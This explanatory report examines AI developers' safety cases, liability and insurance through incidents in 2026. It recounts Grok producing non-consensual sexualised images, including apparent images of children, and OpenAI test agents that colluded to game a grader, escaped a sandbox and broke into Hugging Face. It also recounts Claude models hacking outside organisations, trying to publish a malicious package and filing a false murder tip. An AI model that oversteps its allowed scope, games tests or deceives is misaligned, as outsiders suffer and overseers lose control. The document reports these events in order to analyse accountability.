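Grok belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which at the time also owned the social network X. In late December 2025, X users began replying to photographs of women by asking Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and didn't establish how many showed real people who hadn't consented.

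Some of the victims had X accounts, but they were third parties because other people had uploaded or found their pictures and given Grok the instructions.

xAI had a safety framework. The version it published in August 2025 dealt with two kinds of danger, malicious use and loss of control, and its section on malicious use concentrated on biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It contained a measurable limit, which many frameworks lacked. xAI would release a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted requests in its tests. Had the company applied the same limit to sexualised images, 3 million requests could still have produced almost 150,000 of them. A failure rate that sounds low may be no comfort to strangers when the product has millions of users.

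The company's terms already banned users from depicting real people pornographically, so it had foreseen this type of misuse. "Nudification" apps, which do the same thing, had also existed for years. But a rule for users is not an argument, backed by evidence, that the product will protect the people in the photographs.

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required that argument. The images involved no weapon, autonomous crime or escaped model, and each was a separate incident. The EU's Code, whose safety chapter xAI had signed, comes closer to requiring it. The Code lists intimate images among its examples, but a developer could argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities, because simple apps can make such images too. The best reply would be that Grok was dangerous because of its reach, since anyone on a huge social network could use it on a stranger's photograph in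 seconds, and the victim's friends and colleagues might see the result.

Regulators acted quickly, but under other laws. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. California's attorney general, who also enforces SB 53, announced an investigation on 14 January. He then ordered xAI to stop, citing several laws, including one on deepfake pornography. On 26 January the European Commission began examining whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its service, as the Digital Services Act requires of very large platforms.

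X had already limited image requests in replies to paying subscribers, which restricted who could make the pictures but did little to protect the people shown in them. In mid-January it said it would stop Grok from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothing.

### A ban that starts with one victim

The EU has since dealt with this harm directly by amending the AI Act. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The new wording, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), prohibits selling or using an AI system that makes realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows the person in sexually explicit activities, without their "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A separate clause bans systems that generate child sexual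 abuse material.

One picture of one person can be enough. The person who would be harmed is also the one whose consent is required. This is unusual because a third party decides whether to accept the risk, and neither the developer nor the user can accept it for her.

General-purpose image tools can stay on the market if they have adequate technical safeguards. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. A developer will therefore need some evidence that its safeguards work, but it doesn't have to present that evidence as a safety case.

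The ban is also easier for victims to use than the American laws. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), individuals can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. New York can fine a developer at most $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act.

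The ban's wording may not cover every image that caused the scandal, since a picture of a woman in a bikini doesn't clearly show her intimate parts. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. The ban also covers only a harm that lawmakers already know about, and it came eleven months after the Grok images.

### Why lawmakers set the bar high

Catastrophes deserve special attention because a company may not get a chance to learn from the first one. A document that covered every way a chatbot could upset or mislead someone would be so long that readers could miss the section on biological weapons. High thresholds also limit the number of companies affected. One aim listed in SB 53's findings is to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

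Other laws can deal with smaller harms. Fisher Phillips notes that most state AI laws and proposals are about bias, discrimination or consumer deception. The Utah legislator Doug Fiefia proposes that the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while the states keep authority over deepfakes, fraud and children's safety online (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

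The Grok case partly supports this approach, because regulators were able to use other laws within weeks. But most of those laws applied only after the pictures existed. The main exception was the EU's Digital Services Act, which required an assessment in advance because X is a very large platform. A small company offering the same tool through its own app would have had no such duty. Harms like these can be very large in total even when no single one is big enough to require a developer to explain itself beforehand.

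Relying on other laws also works only while those laws survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that as of 29 November no federal statute had overridden state AI laws. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. It would keep laws that apply to everyone and rules for deployers and users. A state could still punish someone who made a fake nude, but it might be unable to require the developer to assess that danger in advance. One of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed letting states keep laws more protective than the federal one.

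## Safety tests that harmed outsiders: OpenAI, Hugging Face and later disclosures

In July 2026, a model that OpenAI used only internally harmed people outside the company, though the harm was apparently far smaller than the kind California's SB 53 addresses. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability to help decide what safeguards they needed. During the test, the models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face had no say in whether or how OpenAI ran the test.

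### A hacking test with reduced safeguards

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model must find and exploit a software weakness. OpenAI ran the test on agents, copies of a model that each work on a task using software tools. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, to find out the most its models could do. If a model refuses to hack during a test, the developer learns little about how much it could help a criminal who got around the refusals.

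OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some may have been impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The main purpose of the attack seems to have been to find out how the automatic marking worked. Some agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task and went ahead anyway, while others refused.

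Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells with stronger safeguards, played a smaller part.

### Nine days before OpenAI knew

The dates in this table come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reached the internet without permission and used exposed logins belonging to Hugging Face users | An internal team noticed some of the forbidden internet access |
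| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm about the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded an internal service after taking control of it | Took the service offline, made repairs and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing who was behind it | Asked Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
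| 19 July | Another alarm went off at OpenAI | Investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in | Told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | Told the public |

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but by then nine days had passed since the break-in began.

The alarm on 19 July went off because the agents were attacking OpenAI's own network, not because they had attacked someone else's. While investigating, OpenAI found some Hugging Face logins among the agents' files and asked for them to be cancelled. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while dealing with its intruder. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence, so it might eventually have traced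 the attack without OpenAI's help.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several earlier warning signs and failed to act on others. The people who handled the July outage didn't know how significant the agents' messages to each other were, although another team had seen some of this activity in May. OpenAI writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while in a blog post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it writes that they "should have" done so.

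### What the agents took, and who cleaned up

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its code. They obtained keys to its cloud services and internal messaging system. They also downloaded a large private file from a user's account and copied some private data into public areas of the site.

In updates to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, whose login details were already exposed online. The agents also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal said that its own platform was not compromised. OpenAI promised to notify the owners of the affected services, who are not necessarily the holders of the accounts the agents used.

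In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face says it closed the weaknesses, rebuilt servers, replaced credentials, hired outside specialists and reported the attack to the police. It advised users to replace their access keys as a precaution. It found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with the public models and datasets that people download from its site.

Safeguards on other AI models made this work harder. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to help analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, but when it submitted the attacker's commands to leading commercial models, their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, on its own computers. It stressed that this was not an argument against safety measures, but the filters that blocked its requests were of the kind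 that OpenAI had turned off for its test.

OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access to its models for defensive work and helped with the investigation. In its July announcement, OpenAI didn't mention paying for the clean-up. If Hugging Face has paid for it, that cost is an externality of OpenAI's safety testing. The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI over the incident, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. OpenAI says the lawsuit has no merit. The incident also led to proposals for strict liability, which would make developers pay for such harm even if they had been careful.

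### The argument that outsiders were safe

OpenAI's technical report doesn't cite any written argument, made before the test, that the test was safe for people outside the company, but it does describe what OpenAI was relying on. The agents had no direct access to the internet and worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that OpenAI had "tested and validated". In effect, OpenAI's argument was that outsiders were safe because the agents couldn't reach them.

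This argument had an unusual difficulty because the sandbox had to withstand the agents' hacking ability, which the test was meant to measure. Evidence that the sandbox had contained earlier models would therefore have been weak support for the claim that it could contain a stronger one. OpenAI would have needed a safety buffer like the one in Buhl and colleagues' example, but this buffer would have had to cover ability OpenAI hadn't yet measured.

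By 7 July, OpenAI also had evidence against the argument. Agents had reached the internet in May, and responders to the outage had found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing. A reviewer who presumed the test was unsafe would probably have asked what would stop the agents from finding another weakness. They found one within about a day. The Nimrod project team missed a similar chance after the duct ruptured on another aircraft.

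The argument also depended almost entirely on isolation. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and it ran them on much of its other work but not on this test. The reason for turning off the filters doesn't apply to monitors, which can alert staff without stopping a model from attempting its task. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying what the agents did. Even so, leaving out a monitor the company already used elsewhere would be hard to justify under a rule like ALARP.

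It is unclear whether OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, required the company to consider this kind of danger. OpenAI said in July that it would review the incident under the framework after completing its investigation, and the internal safety group that oversees the framework also reviewed the remedies. Neither step shows that anyone had used the framework beforehand to assess the test's risk to outsiders. OpenAI has not said in its accounts of the incident whether the framework applied to testing as well as release.

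### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped running ExploitGym, locked away the research model, and paused part of the training of models it intended to release. At the end of August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI said the cost and delay to its research were substantial.

OpenAI has since strengthened its sandboxes and tightened their internet access. Monitors must now read the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. On 27 June, the on-call staff let the test continue after linking the alarm to unexpected behaviour by the agents. Now, if staff cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the work.

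These measures should protect outsiders, but only one, a new procedure, is specifically about what OpenAI owes them. It will set out who decides on "coordinating affected-party notifications where appropriate". OpenAI's report doesn't give a deadline for telling victims or explain what would make a notification inappropriate.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems, to study the agents' behaviour. A team of two METR employees and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had planned on two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice and provided more data after they pointed out gaps.

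They read or analysed more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted, along with about 1,300 full records of individual agents' work. Because there was so much material, they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

OpenAI set the period the investigators would examine, from 26 June to 13 July. Their review did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, or the company's investigation and planned remedies. The investigators asked what the agents did and why, but not whether OpenAI should have let the test continue on 27 June or resumed testing in July, decisions that mattered at least as much to Hugging Face.

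OpenAI could also remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR says that, apart from cases marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It admits that it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future when making some judgement calls, but it stands by its findings.

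A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for these terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that America's National Transportation Safety Board has in accident investigations, by law if necessary. The commenter has a point, because a company that chooses the questions can keep its own decisions out of the answers. But no such law required OpenAI to give anyone access, and METR probably learned far more than it could have without it.

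METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and training data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results. Anthropic later agreed to give METR at least eight weeks to investigate Anthropic's incidents.

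### Anthropic, Meta and a shared testing company

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing records of its own hacking tests. It found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, and it stopped all such tests the same day. The earliest incidents were in April, about three months before Anthropic noticed them. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) and the Associated Press report that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed either.

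In the incident that most worried Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. That could have exposed anyone who downloaded the package, as well as the organisation whose systems Claude broke into. Anthropic found that Claude tended to dismiss or misread evidence that it was on the real internet.

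Claude had some reason to be confused, because Anthropic had told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access. This was wrong, and Anthropic attributed the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the AI security company that built the test environment. Anthropic had relied on Irregular's environment to block internet access without checking that it did.

The same environment caused incidents at other developers. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had exploited a weakness in another company's systems after a mistake by Irregular gave the model internet access. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) cites a report that the model also changed something in that company's internal system. Meta learned of the incident from Irregular and promised a full account once it had the facts.

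OpenAI had also just disclosed a second break-in, separate from the one at Hugging Face. Griffin and Metz, in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, cite an unnamed person familiar with the matter as saying that it happened in the same Irregular test. One faulty set-up had apparently allowed models from three competing developers to attack outsiders. Each developer could have assessed its own model carefully and still missed this common mode failure. Irregular said the problem was no longer present and that it was preparing guidance on running such tests securely.

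### A false tip about a murder

The next disclosure came from tests that weren't about hacking. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. Claude filled in the tip form, claiming to remember someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect.

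Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not prohibited submitting forms. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that, in Anthropic's reading of the record, Claude seemed to be making up example content rather than trying to deceive anyone. The tip would still have misled a detective who believed it.

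The police system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on 7 October. On 9 October, it published the case in a report on unintended actions by its models.

The police department said it had found no sign of a breach of its systems but called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". It also said that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families and investigators" (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*). These people, and anyone who happened to fit a suspect's description, had no connection to Anthropic but could have suffered if the tip had got through.

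The report also said that one Claude model had run commands on a university's server, others had submitted government forms by mistake, and Claude Mythos 5 had twice reached public data without paying the usual fee. Anthropic said it had notified every government agency involved and that the real-world effects were minimal. It considered these cases much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could show that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* adds that the company moved some public tests offline and abandoned others. Anthropic also built tools to block unsafe actions, and they stopped every reported case in its tests. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well the tools would handle new kinds of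 mistakes.

### Whether the tests were worth the risk

There is a strong case for testing dangerous abilities, and stopping such tests could leave outsiders worse off. A developer that doesn't know how well its model can hack can't choose suitable safeguards, which endangers everyone with a computer system to protect. That includes Hugging Face, so it benefits from these tests too.

But the agents didn't need access to Hugging Face for OpenAI to measure their ability on ExploitGym. A developer eventually has to test a driverless car near real pedestrians to learn how it behaves around them, whereas the hacking tasks were supposed to take place inside the sandbox. The escape made the results less useful, because the agents were looking for ways to cheat instead of solving the tasks. OpenAI did learn that its models could break into well-defended systems, and it reported the flaws they had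 found to the software's maker. Those were real benefits, but OpenAI couldn't have cited them beforehand to justify exposing Hugging Face.

Anthropic's tests on web pages are a harder case, because a developer may eventually have to let a model use some live websites to find out how it behaves on them. A person familiar with the hacking tests told CNN that some of the environments used in those tests also allow limited internet access for realism. A developer could use copies of websites, or ask their owners for permission, but this would take longer and cover fewer sites. Anthropic protects outsiders now by cutting off live access, but it may learn less about mistakes that Claude could make once customers use it on the same sites.

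A developer can't realistically ask everyone for permission when an agent might end up anywhere on the internet. OpenAI could hardly have asked Hugging Face to consent to an attack that nobody intended. But a developer can plan for isolation to fail by monitoring the test, deciding in advance what will stop it, and committing to tell victims promptly and pay for the damage. In both the Hugging Face and Philadelphia cases, the developer's own precautions failed and outsiders' defences limited the harm, though the outsiders didn't know those defences were the last safeguard in a developer's test. Hugging Face's security system caught the intruder, and a police spam filter caught the tip.

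## Limited liability in exchange for a published safety report

If an AI agent did far more damage than the ones that broke into Hugging Face, its victims would probably sue the developer. Five months before that break-in, an Illinois state senator introduced a bill that would have blocked such lawsuits after the worst accidents, provided the developer had published certain safety documents.

### What Senate Bill 3444 offered

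Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's proposed *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), on 4 February. It would have protected developers from liability for "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. California's SB 53 has similar categories, but its threshold is more than 50 people.

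A developer could claim the protection on three conditions:

- it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly
- it had published a safety protocol and followed it up to the model's release
- it had published a report at release that summarised its test results and what it had done about any risks

A developer would not have lost its protection through ordinary carelessness. Because the protection covered only the largest harms, the victims of a careless developer could have sued if its model killed 99 people, but not if it killed 100 in the same way.

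The bill did not require anyone to judge the quality of the documents. The protocol had to contain a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests, thresholds and safeguards, but the bill set no standard for any of them. The protocol also had to state whether outsiders would assess the risk, but the developer did not have to arrange such an assessment. The developer could redact trade secrets and proprietary information. In a lawsuit, a court might have checked that the documents covered the listed topics, but a developer with weak tests could have described them accurately and kept its protection.

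A developer with a similar protocol could instead qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's rules for general-purpose models or by letting a US federal agency test its models. The EU option would have been much more demanding, because the Code of Practice requires a developer to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The federal option required the developer to allow the tests, but not to do well in them.

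### OpenAI's support and the bill's fate

OpenAI testified for the bill. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* calls this a notable change for a company that had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills. An OpenAI spokesperson said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*).

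Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Two law professors also criticized it. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that a company's state of mind usually doesn't matter when its activities are highly dangerous, and that intent would be very hard to prove in a case about AI. Gabriel Weil objected that developers would get near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for very little.

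By mid-May, OpenAI had backed away from the liability protection. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes written testimony in which OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor". She said the company had supported the bill for its contribution to a coordinated approach to safety and had said nothing about the liability protection. This is hard to reconcile with the bill's text, which required developers to publish the documents only if they wanted that protection. The bill's sponsor had also called it "an initiative of OpenAI".

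The Illinois General Assembly's official history of the bill, *SB3444* (2026), records no committee vote. The Senate returned the bill to its Assignments Committee on 22 May, and the legislative tracker BillTrack50 (2026) still listed it as in committee in July.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported a different bill, SB 315. It passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that the governor signed it on 6 July. The largest developers will have to publish a safety framework and hire outside auditors to check that they follow it. The audit requirement takes effect in January 2028, according to the law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

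TechNet, a group of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. A company could also pass its audit easily by promising little in its framework. The state can fine developers up to $3 million per violation, but the law gives injured people no new right to sue.

### Why a company undervalues the largest harms

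A developer that may have to pay damages has a financial reason to consider outsiders in its safety case. A precaution that protects only outsiders can save the developer money by reducing the damages it expects to pay.

But a company can't pay more than it has. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it couldn't pay what a court might order. The judgment-proof problem is that such a company has too little financial reason to prevent harm beyond what it could pay for.

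Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, and its developer has $100 billion. A precaution costing $300 million would halve that chance, which reduces it by 0.05 percentage points. The expected savings are:

- for society, 0.0005 × $1 trillion = $500 million
- for the developer, 0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

Society would gain a net $200 million from the precaution, but the developer would lose $250 million. The developer would break even only if it had $600 billion to lose. HSE's approach to ALARP would require the precaution.

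The $100 billion is everything the developer has, so counting lost customers wouldn't change the result. A high share price might not help much either, since a catastrophe could destroy most of the company's market value before the victims received anything. The developer's executives may care about more than money, especially because they and their families might be among the victims.

SB 3444 would have reduced the developer's $50 million saving to zero, as long as the developer hadn't been reckless. The protection would have made an even bigger difference for harms between $1 billion and $100 billion, because this developer could pay for those in full and ordinary liability would therefore give it the right incentive.

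### Negligence

The Trump administration prefers liability to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). On 9 October, a new White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but didn't specify what would happen if they failed to (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

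Existing law may not cover every case. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts by itself. Weil told Bloomberg that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". It is also unclear how courts would divide responsibility between a model's developer and the business using it.

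Many victims would have to rely on negligence law. According to Keith (2026), in *Panel*, they would generally have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused them an injury the law recognises. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo says that if courts consider AI socially useful, they are unlikely to hold AI companies liable without proof of negligence. He thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

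A good safety case could help a developer defend itself, because it records the dangers the developer considered, the precautions it took and why it rejected others. It could also help the victims if it shows that the developer knew about a danger and did nothing, or never considered the people who were hurt. Both possibilities give the developer a reason to do the analysis properly.

But courts may ask only narrow questions about that analysis. A blog post from LawAI, a legal research institute, compares this to a car crash case, in which a court would ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the benefits of driving an SUV instead of a lighter car justified the extra danger to third parties. The post predicts that courts will similarly ask whether an AI company used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it was reasonable to build that kind of model.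 Established practice may also be a low standard, given how poorly companies' frameworks scored in SaferAI's study.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed after the incidents of 2026, would apply a standard like negligence to hacking by AI agents. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to implement reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Murphy said that heads of AI companies could go to prison. The threat of prison might influence executives even when the possible harm exceeds their company's assets.

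### Strict liability after the incidents of 2026

*Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) illustrates strict liability with the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places is responsible for anyone the tiger hurts, whatever precautions the owner took. Kahn reports that applying strict liability to AI gained support as developers disclosed more incidents.

Representative Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, released a draft bill in October that would apply this rule to AI developers. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Rhode Island lawmakers had earlier considered a bill with a similar standard, which AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* describes.

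The best argument for strict liability is probably that victims can't prove a developer was careless when its design, training and safety decisions are hidden inside the company. The Future of Life Institute's *Strict liability model bill one pager* (2026) makes this point and adds that developers use contracts to pass liability to smaller businesses, which have little ability to test or fix the model. The same problem arises with the note-taker, where a hospital accepts a hazard that only the developer can reduce. Strict liability would also make a developer consider the cost of harms that no known precaution can prevent, including when it decides whether to build a model.

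It would not solve the judgment-proof problem, though. The table again covers the developer with $100 billion. The negligence row is for a case in which a court would consider it careless to leave out the $300 million precaution, the victims could prove the omission, and the developer would owe nothing if it took the precaution.

| Rule | Expected damages without the precaution | Expected damages with it | Developer's saving |
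|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3444's protection | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Negligence | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |
| Strict liability | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |

Negligence gives the developer a stronger incentive here because taking the precaution would free it from liability, whereas under strict liability it would still have to pay if the catastrophe happened anyway. But the precaution's expected saving to the developer isn't close to $300 million under either rule. The advantage of negligence also shrinks if the victims can't find out what the developer left out. If they had only a 50 percent chance of proving it, the expected saving would be the same under both rules.

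Among the other objections to strict liability, the most common is that it discourages innovation. Kahn adds that it could curtail open-source AI and push developers to compete with their own customers. Both of these effects are plausible. A developer can't control a model that anyone can download and modify, and if it has to pay for customers' mistakes, it might prefer to run a risky service itself.

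*Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should reconsider its embrace of strict liability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the case for strict liability often depends on faulty analogies and that political support for it would be hard to win. The second point looks weaker since Trahan's draft, although the draft is still far from becoming law.

Applying existing product law to AI wouldn't necessarily produce strict liability. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that influential guidance for American judges changed the test for design defects in 1998. Courts that follow it weigh a design's risks against its usefulness, which is closer to negligence than to strict liability.

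### Compulsory insurance and what insurers exclude

A government could require developers to insure themselves, as EU law requires offshore oil companies to show that they could pay for a spill. If an insurer covered the full $1 trillion in the example, it would have to charge at least $1 billion to break even, or $500 million if the developer took the precaution. The developer could save $500 million on premiums by spending $300 million on the precaution, so its financial interest would match society's.

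No insurer sells close to that much cover. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story from October 2026, reports that the reinsurer Munich Re offers a policy that pays up to $50 million for errors by AI models, one twenty-thousandth of the harm in the example. The head of Testudo, a specialist AI insurer, said that the largest developers would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Some industry officials want the government to cover the largest losses, which would leave taxpayers with much of the risk.

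Other insurers are preparing to cover less. Verisk, which supplies insurers with standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026 and is considering more, including for AI agents. Insurers can add these exclusions to general liability policies, which businesses buy to pay for injuries to other people and damage to their property. AIG and Chubb are among the companies that now have this option, and AIG said it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically.

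Excluding AI risks from a business's insurance policy can hurt third parties. If an AI agent injures someone who has never dealt with the business, that person might win in court and find that neither the business nor an insurer can pay. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of insured AI risks are still "silent", meaning that the policy neither explicitly covers nor excludes them. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, warned insurers in October that exclusions would be a "backward step" and lead to more disputes. It plans to recommend that clients look for another insurer if theirs imposes exclusions.

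Insurance could still improve safety arguments. Insurers often run simulations to estimate how likely a model is to make errors, and they can demand safeguards as a condition of cover. An insurer loses money if it approves a dangerous system, unlike QinetiQ, whose customer wanted the Nimrod safety case signed. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million has little financial reason to examine how a $50 million loss might grow into a $1 trillion one.

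### The nuclear model

One way to raise more money is to make the whole industry contribute. Keith reported that speakers at a Congressional Internet Caucus panel in October 2026 discussed a proposal for mandatory insurance based on the Price-Anderson Act. Under this 1957 law, American nuclear operators buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all of them pay into a shared fund. In return, the law caps their total liability.

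Suppose ten AI developers agree to pay up to $20 billion each after a catastrophe caused by any of them, and owe nothing more. Victims could receive $200 billion, twice what the developer in the example could pay by itself. They would still bear $800 billion of the $1 trillion loss.

The cap would weaken that developer's own incentive. Because it could lose only $20 billion in damages, the precaution would save it an expected $10 million instead of $50 million. The other nine would save $90 million between them, so they would have a reason to inspect its safety work and press for improvements. But the ten together would save only $100 million, which would not justify spending $300 million. Developers might also need permission to cooperate, and Hawley has rejected proposals to exempt them from competition law.

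A Price-Anderson scheme is better at compensating victims than at preventing accidents. In nuclear power, prevention depends mainly on regulators, who can refuse to license a plant. SB 3444 would have limited developers' liability without a compensation fund or a regulator with similar power.

### Whether liability makes developers less candid

Anything a developer writes in a safety case could become evidence against the developer, so a cautious lawyer might advise keeping the document short and vague and leaving out doubts. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) sets out the argument for offering immunity as a "carrot" in return for measures such as audits and disclosure. In principle, a company that no longer fears lawsuits can be fully open about its practices.

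Some of the 2026 proposals could create this problem. Under Hawley and Murphy's bill, a test showing that an agent can hack could later prove that its developer knew about the danger. The words "had reason to know" would at least make it harder for a developer to escape liability by not testing.

David Sacks, a member of the White House task force, thought insurance would also give a voluntary industry agreement more force, according to Hindustan Times. If developers reported safety problems internally under the agreement, an insurer could sometimes use those reports to deny executives cover for personal liability. That risk could also give executives a reason to discourage staff from writing problems down.

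Direct evidence that liability has made AI developers less candid is hard to find, and ARI argues for immunity without measuring this effect. The disclosures of 2026 are weak evidence against it. OpenAI and Anthropic published long accounts of accidents that could expose them to claims, and OpenAI was already facing a lawsuit when Anthropic published its October report. But the companies chose what to include, and nobody knows what they would have written without fear of being sued.

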